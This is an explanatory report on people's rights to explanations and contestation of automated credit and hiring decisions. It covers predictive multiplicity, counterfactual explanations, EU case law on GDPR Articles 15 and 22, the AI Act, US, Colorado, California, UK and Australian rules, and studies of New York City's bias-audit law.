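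The explanations can also be unstable. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, all scored 1, largely because they rely on random sampling or random starting points. SHAP, which divides the credit for a result among the inputs, scored 4. The researchers based these scores on their expert judgement of the published literature, revising first drafts from ChatGPT, and did not run the methods themselves. Still, a lender could easily dismiss a challenge based on an explanation that changes when someone runs the software again.

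In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view by deriving requirements for explanations from several fields of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each field needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods did not fully satisfy any field's requirements. The methods fell short mainly in correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does, and in estimates of how far people can rely on it.

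### Evidence against the decision itself

The applicant's most straightforward argument is that the lender used wrong data. She proves that she owes £4,000, the lender enters the correct figure, and its model returns 0.64. In the notation above, p̂(x̃) is below the threshold and p̂(x) is above it. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the refusal is then epistemically incorrect if the model is right about people in general. The lender could defend the refusal only by doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

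To make this argument, she has to know what is on file, including facts she never supplied. Lenders add credit histories, public records and court judgments, and some of these may belong to someone else, as Catherine Taylor discovered. She must also know whether the error changed the decision. If the correction had raised her estimate only to 0.59, the refusal would still stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which would let people enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's result for each.

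Suppose the file is accurate and the model still gives her 0.57. The lender could have ended up with many other models. Its data scientists chose a type of model and various settings, partly from knowledge of lending and partly from habit, and training began from an arbitrary random number. Other choices would have produced models that perform about as well overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

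The lender repeats its selection process with fresh choices and obtains 100 equally good models. Of these, 41 approve the applicant and 59 refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are accurate,

the chance that a randomly drawn model errs on her ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.41, 0.59) = 0.41.

Only one decision about her is epistemically correct, so either the 59 models that refuse her are wrong or the 41 that approve her are. At least 41% of the models are therefore wrong about her.

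The 41% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows which one the lender will use. It does not mean that her refusal has at least a 41% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the lender's model got her case right, and only models the lender did not use got it wrong. To estimate the probability that this refusal is wrong, someone would also need to know how likely it was that approval was correct in the first place. Counting the models' decisions cannot settle that, because the models were all trained on the same data and may share a mistake. If all 100 refused her, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong.

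The bound is also a poor measure of how strong her case is. If 99 of the models approved her and the lender happened to use one that did not, the bound would be only 0.01, although she would have far more reason to complain than with 41 approvals. She should therefore ask for both the bound and the number of models that would have approved her. The figure is also an estimate, since another hundred models might give 0.37 or 0.45, and on average the method slightly understates the true bound.

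Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, but in the loan example it isn't enough to reverse the refusal. Most of the equally good models refuse the applicant, so a lender that went by the majority would refuse her again. The 41 approvals show that the result depended heavily on choices that had nothing to do with her, which is a good reason for a person to review her application. Knowing why the models disagree would help the reviewer. If their estimates all lie close to 0.60, she is a borderline applicant, whereas a range from 0.20 to 0.90 would suggest that the lender's data contain little about people like her.

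A decision based on a correct file and a good model can still miss an important fact. Suppose the applicant has just signed a contract for a permanent job, and the application form has no field for it. Her probability of repayment is 0.57 given the features on file, but 0.66 given those features and the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact e overruling evidence when the probability of repayment is at or below τ given x, but above τ given x and e. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces handwritten notes, earlier drafts or a version history showing that she wrote the text herself.

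They support this ground with the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947: people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that an ideal predictor makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when it takes extra features into account. The proof counts every mistake equally, and its result is guaranteed only for a threshold of 0.50. A lender with a threshold of 0.60 in effect treats a bad loan as one and a half times as costly as refusing a good one. For that lender, extra information can sometimes increase the number of mistakes, but it will not raise their expected cost, so the case for listening to the applicant still holds.

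In practice, the lender has no model that includes the job contract, so the applicant has to argue for how much it should count, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly in general or is uncertain about the applicant.

The proposals by Freiesleben and colleagues would require lenders to train extra models, open their files, answer queries and read what people send in. This would cost money and may expose trade secrets. They reply that a right to contest is close to meaningless without such information, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They think European data protection law arguably already entitles people to this information.

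### Enough to reopen a case

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contesting a decision. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the German applicant who should have asked for 38 more may well have a case. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that most models make errors somewhere, so an error in a nearby case is a very weak sign that this refusal was wrong, though they accept that it can be a starting point.

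The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what a person should have to show, and when, and less about what counterfactuals reveal. An applicant who must prove an error before anyone will look at her file needs much more information than one who only has to raise a reasonable doubt. The lower standard requires the lender to do more reviews, many of which will confirm the original decision.

Discrimination is a stronger example for Huang and Grote. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. His complaint is that the decision depended on his race, and the counterfactual is direct evidence of that. The argument about nearby errors doesn't apply, because it was about accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside. Huang and Grote add that the counterfactual need not describe the smallest change. In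 their example, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by some measure, but Kenji can still object that race affected the decision.

It is hard for one explanation to support both recourse and a discrimination complaint. People seeking recourse need to know which factors they can change, such as experience or savings. A discrimination complaint depends on knowing whether the organisation used factors it should not have, such as race or sex, which people mostly cannot change. An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

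Disclosing everything relevant is also difficult. A model might reject a woman of colour who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a man of colour, but accepted as a white man. Only a test that changes both features together would reveal this, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,023 combinations.

Some people also need knowledge that no counterfactual contains. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. His diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and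 colleagues' sense. The counterfactual helps him see that the diagnosis matters, but only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are related. Experiments can test whether people understand even simple counterfactuals without help.

The two papers largely agree about wrong data. A counterfactual exposes a mistake in a person's file only if it mentions the incorrect item. If the loan applicant owes £4,000 and the lender told her that she would have qualified with debts below £6,000, she would notice that something was wrong. The counterfactual about her income would not reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that the organisation should simply show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

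For other grounds, Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model, much like the what-if access above. A person could then test several suspicions, and the organisation could not choose the answers in advance. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People might waste their few questions, since they often don't know which of their circumstances are relevant. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but needs a doctor to ask about the right ones. They therefore recommend case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, similar to the free advocates Vredenburgh proposed, and leave open how much of the cost institutions should have to bear.

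### Reasons for the decision

Knowing how a model arrived at a result does not tell the applicant why the lender was entitled to act on it. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the law should require an account of why the decision was justified, which he calls a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which consists of the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but the written judgment still has to rest on facts and law, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks technical explanations often give consumers something like a description of brain activity.

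A lender might tell a borrower that being 55 contributed 40% to her rejection. Górski doubts that most people could do anything with such a number. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts marked to show which passages had most influenced a model. He calls giving people such material a "regulatory fiction", because the organisation complies on paper but the recipient is no better off. A justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that consults an expert. The court may nearly always follow the expert, but it cannot simply state in its judgment that the expert has decided.

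*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) makes a related argument about legal reasoning, where decisions have to withstand an opponent's challenges. It calls for justifications that are "contestable, defeasible, and normative" instead of generic scores for the importance of each input. A defeasible justification is one that new considerations can defeat, as the job contract might defeat the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

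Górski's case against technical explanations is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, and that a borrower could use this in court. The 40% figure would then be what she needed. But justifications can also mislead, because someone can write a persuasive one afterwards that has little to do with how the decision was made. A lender could cite the applicant's debts when the model had relied mainly on her postcode. If she disproved the claim about her debts, the lender might give her another reason. To detect the mismatch, she or someone acting for her would need access to the model as well as the lender's argument.

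An honest justification would still help the loan applicant. It would have to include the claim that she owes £9,000, which she could immediately correct. It would also have to justify the lender's rule, which Freiesleben and colleagues take as given. In their framework, an applicant with an accurate file, no new facts and a true probability of repaying of 0.57 has no grounds to contest the decision, but she could still ask why the lender turns away people who will probably repay.

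## What does the law entitle people to be told?

Where the loan applicant lives strongly affects whether she can find out that the lender counted a car loan she has paid off. Legislatures have rarely given people a general right to know why an institution decided against them. They have mostly required disclosure in particular circumstances, such as when a lender refuses credit, an institution uses a credit report, or a computer makes a decision alone. To use these rights, she has to know which circumstance applies to her, and the institution may not have told her.

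### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The recitals, explanatory passages placed before the binding articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

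Organisations can still make such decisions when a contract requires them, when legislation authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Articles 13 and 14 set out what organisations must tell people unprompted, the first when the data came from the person and the second when it came from somewhere else. Organisations must disclose that they make decisions of this kind, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, together with a copy of their data. The organisation normally has one month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy. The unprompted information is usually in a privacy policy written before the decision,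 so a refused applicant who wants to know more will generally have to ask.

The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a loan officer seriously weighs the model's estimate against other evidence, the applicant can still get a copy of her data, but the duty to explain the logic does not clearly apply.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22 does not. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed. They noted that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also argued that a notice under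 Article 13 or 14 goes out before any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so in their view it requires only the same general description, even when someone asks after a refusal.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it. Their practical test is whether the information enables her to use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Malgieri and Comandé argued the same year for a right to "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand the processing as well as see it.

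A lender could satisfy the first reading by giving the loan applicant a page about how credit scoring works, but under the second it would have to tell her something about her own refusal. The question of which reading was correct stayed open for almost eight years.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 fits credit scoring badly because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a poor score from the agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also maintained that it only supplied information and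 its customers made the decisions. The lender would not normally have known how the score was calculated, so OQ could not get an explanation from either company.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account of lending practice, in which an insufficient score nearly always led to a refusal. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. A person in OQ's position can now ask the agency that produced the score to explain it.

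The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, and the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted it, as Michalsons notes. The Court also did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several might keep both itself and SCHUFA outside the article.

### The ten-euro phone contract

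A phone company refused an Austrian customer, called CK in court documents, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

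The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic. The company argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying any more, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The company still gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued the city.

The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to work out what an adequate answer would contain. The expert wanted CK to receive:

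- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. The Vienna court worried that without such a check, any company could give false information, and it referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

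In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. People have the right to this information mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), considers the old debate over. The ruling does settle that the right exists, but only for decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22.

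The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, intelligible and easy to access. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated, and it cannot fulfil it by handing over a formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges therefore expected an explanation that was simpler and more useful than much of what the expert had listed.

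They suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and other colleagues had proposed in the same year that she denied the right existed. The national court still decides what is sufficient in a particular case.

A counterfactual about income would still not reveal the car loan in the applicant's file. The judgment addresses this by separating the right to an explanation, which covers the logic behind the decision, from the general right of access, which lets people check whether their data are correct. The applicant should therefore request both the explanation and her data.

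The Court of Justice of the EU also addressed the favourable score that CK had received. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different profile and withheld it from her, she was entitled to see that profile. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the result in that profile and why the result differed from the one it had given her. A company therefore cannot satisfy the law by explaining, even truthfully, a calculation that played no part in the decision.

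But the judges did not give people a general right to the material they need to verify an explanation. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, adds that it is unclear what a company must provide when its own developers don't fully understand the model. A counterfactual for such a model may take considerable work to produce and still be approximate. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service companies, alerting it to the ruling.

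### What happens when a company claims a trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business or trade secret. The judgment in CK's case rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case.

A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the person's need for the information against the company's interest in secrecy, then decides whether the company must disclose all, some or none of that part. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for comparison. Whatever the decision, the person must receive some information.

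This means the company no longer makes the first decision about secrecy, but a person may have to start proceedings to get the disputed information and then trust someone else's reading of it. CMS notes that the judgment does not settle how much companies must hand over or what safeguards will protect that information. Data Protection Report questions whether authorities will have the expertise to understand what they receive, and asks how a company could appeal before an order takes effect.

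CK waited more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour for the ruling from Luxembourg, and her case then went back to the court in Vienna.

### Newer European rights

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit partly fills the gap left by the word "solely". Member states have had to apply their implementing laws since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

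The lender must tell her about these rights. If it refuses her, it must say so without delay and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment was automated. If it refuses her because of a credit database, it must also identify the database and the categories of data it took into account. This is considerably better than a privacy policy, because the information arrives with the refusal. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. It also would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract, under which the customer pays for a service as she receives it, is not a credit agreement.

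Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, grants a broader right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in a field the act lists, such as employment, education, public benefits, migration or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

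Article 86 applies even when a human made the decision, so it is most useful to people such as job applicants and visa applicants whose cases a manager or official has looked at. It adds less for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. By March 2025, over a year before the article was due to apply, a national court had asked the Court of Justice to interpret it.

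### Has the digital omnibus changed these rights?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its AI part, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as credit and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Goodwin reports in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists Article 26(11) of the AI Act among the postponed provisions. That article requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist a decision about them.

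It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, and a deployer could argue that until they apply there are no high-risk systems to explain. The act also largely exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly, and the omnibus moved that cut-off too. A person who relied on Article 86 now would have an arguable case at best, and would not have the notice that tells her when to use it.

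The omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the rewrite for abandoning the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also proposed changing the grounds on which organisations can charge for access requests or refuse them (Arendt, *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*). The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

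The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the member states can negotiate a final text. Until then, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 apply as the Court has interpreted them. Neither part of the omnibus alters the Consumer Credit Directive.

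### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It must generally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it offers reasons only on request, she has 60 days to ask for them.

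Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the notice to state the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address too briefly.

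The Fair Credit Reporting Act instead applies when an organisation takes an adverse step based at least partly on a report from a consumer reporting agency, whether the person wanted a loan, a job, a flat or a phone contract. The organisation must name the agency and tell the person she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. An employer must provide a copy of the report before acting on it. An American in CK's position should therefore have received the score behind the refusal without going to court.

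Neither act depends on whether a computer made the decision, so the applicant does not have to prove that one did, but the lender also does not have to mention a model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In 2022 it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use a complex model. In 2023 it added that they cannot pick the nearest item from a sample list if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For instance, someone refused credit because of her shopping habits would learn little from "insufficient projected income". In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one from 2024 on algorithmic scores in hiring. Such guidance explains existing duties, so withdrawing it does not repeal the statutes or Regulation B. But the withdrawal makes it harder to predict what the bureau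 will require of a lender whose model uses thousands of weak signals.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it, a pending legal challenge by the company x.AI could delay the start, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

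The law's trigger is much broader than the GDPR's. A system's output only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, although many insurers and health-care organisations can comply through other rules or are largely exempt. It also excludes systems for preventing fraud.

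Before using such a system, a deployer must give people a clear notice, for which a prominent link or sign near the point of contact is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for requesting the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
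- an explanation of her rights to correct data and obtain a human review

This list does not expressly include the reasons for the decision. The 2024 law would have required deployers to state the principal reasons, but the legislature dropped that wording. A refused job applicant might therefore learn the name and version of the program that ranked her, and that it used her CV and an online assessment, but not why she came near the bottom. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, which could require more detail.

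The right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The loan applicant could correct the £9,000 debt but could not demand that the lender change the 0.57. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the system. But the deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer can also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something. Unlike in the European procedure, it does not have to show the secret to anyone else first. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, which only the attorney general can enforce.

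Lenders do not need to send a second notice if their federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. In lending, then, Colorado's law mainly adds information about the system to the reasons that federal law already guarantees. Its omission of a requirement to give reasons matters more in hiring, where no general federal law requires them. New York City's hiring law also focuses on notice and audits.

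California's privacy regulator took nearly the opposite approach. Its rules on automated technology for significant decisions apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business therefore avoids them if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Businesses that the rules cover must comply by 1 January 2027.

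People covered by the rules are entitled to more information than people in Colorado. Before using the technology, the business must give them a notice explaining what it is for, how it works, and how to opt out where that right applies. On request, the business must explain the technology's logic clearly enough for them to understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them, and must say how it used that output to reach the decision. Trade secrets are again exempt.

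These rules cover lending in principle, but California's privacy act exempts much of what credit reporting agencies do and personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs. Most people refused an ordinary bank loan must therefore still rely on the federal notices. The state's right to an explanation is likely to matter more to job applicants, tenants and students.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

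Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most ordinary legal grounds, and strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When they do, they must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

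Article 15 still gives people the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after the transition period ended in 2020, so British courts can take them into account but do not have to follow them. A lender could try to revive the argument that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made in 2017, although the new text expressly mentions information about decisions already taken.

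From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must tell the public about certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, when a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must list the kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions. An organisation does not have to notify the person affected at the time or explain the result. Borrowers who are refused credit have an older right to be told when information from a credit report contributed to the refusal, and which agency supplied it.

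### One refused borrower under five sets of rules

Suppose the loan applicant applies for the same ordinary consumer loan in each place. The lender's model rejects her application with no human involvement, based partly on a credit agency's file that still shows the £5,000 car loan. In Australia and Colorado, she applies after the new rules take effect.

American federal law probably gives her the quickest way to find the mistake. The notice might list "excessive obligations in relation to income", which directs her to her debts, and it states where to get the file. European law gives her a right to a fuller explanation and to have a person reconsider the decision, but she has to ask, and the lender could answer by telling her what income would have got her the loan. She would find the car loan only by also requesting her data. In Australia she could find the error through the credit agency,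 but nobody would have to tell her that her debts were the problem.

The last column lists information the law does not guarantee her, though a lender could volunteer it or a court could order its disclosure. She can't count on learning in any of these places that 41 of 100 equally good models would have approved her.

| Rules | Told without asking | Must request | May never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
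| EU: GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive | That the lender refused her after an automated assessment; her rights to an explanation and review; the credit database, if it led to the refusal | An explanation of the assessment; a copy of her data; a human review | The formula and the 0.60 threshold |
| US federal law | The main reasons, or her right to ask for them; any credit score used and its key factors; the credit agency's name | A free copy of her credit report; correction of errors | Whether a model decided; how much each reason counted; what would have changed the result |
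| Colorado, in addition to federal law | That the lender uses an automated system; the system's role in the refusal; her rights | The system's name, version and developer; the types and sources of data; correction; a human review, if commercially reasonable | How the system combined her data; anything withheld as a trade secret |
| United Kingdom | Information about the automated decision; the credit agency's name, if its information led to the refusal | Meaningful information about the logic; a copy of her data; a human review | The formula and the threshold; possibly the reasons for her own result, until a court settles how much lenders must explain |
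| Australia | That a credit report contributed to the refusal, and which agency supplied it; general information in a privacy policy | Her credit file; correction of errors | Why the model refused her; whether it decided alone in her case |

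## Do organisations make the disclosures the law requires?

A right to disclosure helps the loan applicant only if the lender complies. If she receives no notice, she usually can't tell whether the lender broke the law or had no duty to notify her. Outside researchers face the same problem when they measure compliance. They have studied it most closely in New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial decision software, in this case for hiring and promotion.

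### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated employment decision tool, a program that scores, classifies or ranks people who want a job or a promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish a summary of the latest results on their website. They must also tell candidates in the city that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

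Auditors compare how often the tool favours each group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American enforcement agencies suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8 (the four-fifths threshold), but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer whose audit gives a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law by publishing it, although the employer may then have to defend the result under discrimination law.

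The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a recruiter's opinion. An employer that gives the output and the interview equal weight therefore has no duties under the law, but would have them if it gave the output slightly more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and candidates have no formal way to challenge that decision.

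### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required audits and notices as a job seeker would, about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

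These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new trade. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or kept a bad result private. A missing notice may also be lawful, because employers can send notices by email or post after someone applies, and the students did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which the public can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that any particular one does not. They couldn't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers.

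The employers' replies were little help. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Even the published documents were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Fewer than a third of the documents they took for bias audits actually were. Employers had scattered the real audits among privacy policies, diversity statements and page footers, and one had prefaced its audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

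Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private, though the tools may have been fair. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The interviews don't show how many audits were withheld, but they are a reason not to assume that the published ones are typical.

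### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analysed 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit it could find up to November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests violations, but it can't be used as a violation rate because not all tracking software scores or ranks people.

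In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the reassuring figure from the earlier study, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one of them is low.

The audits also leave out many people. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the applicants. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, without stating their sex. If x is the number of such people, and all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between these limits:

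selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

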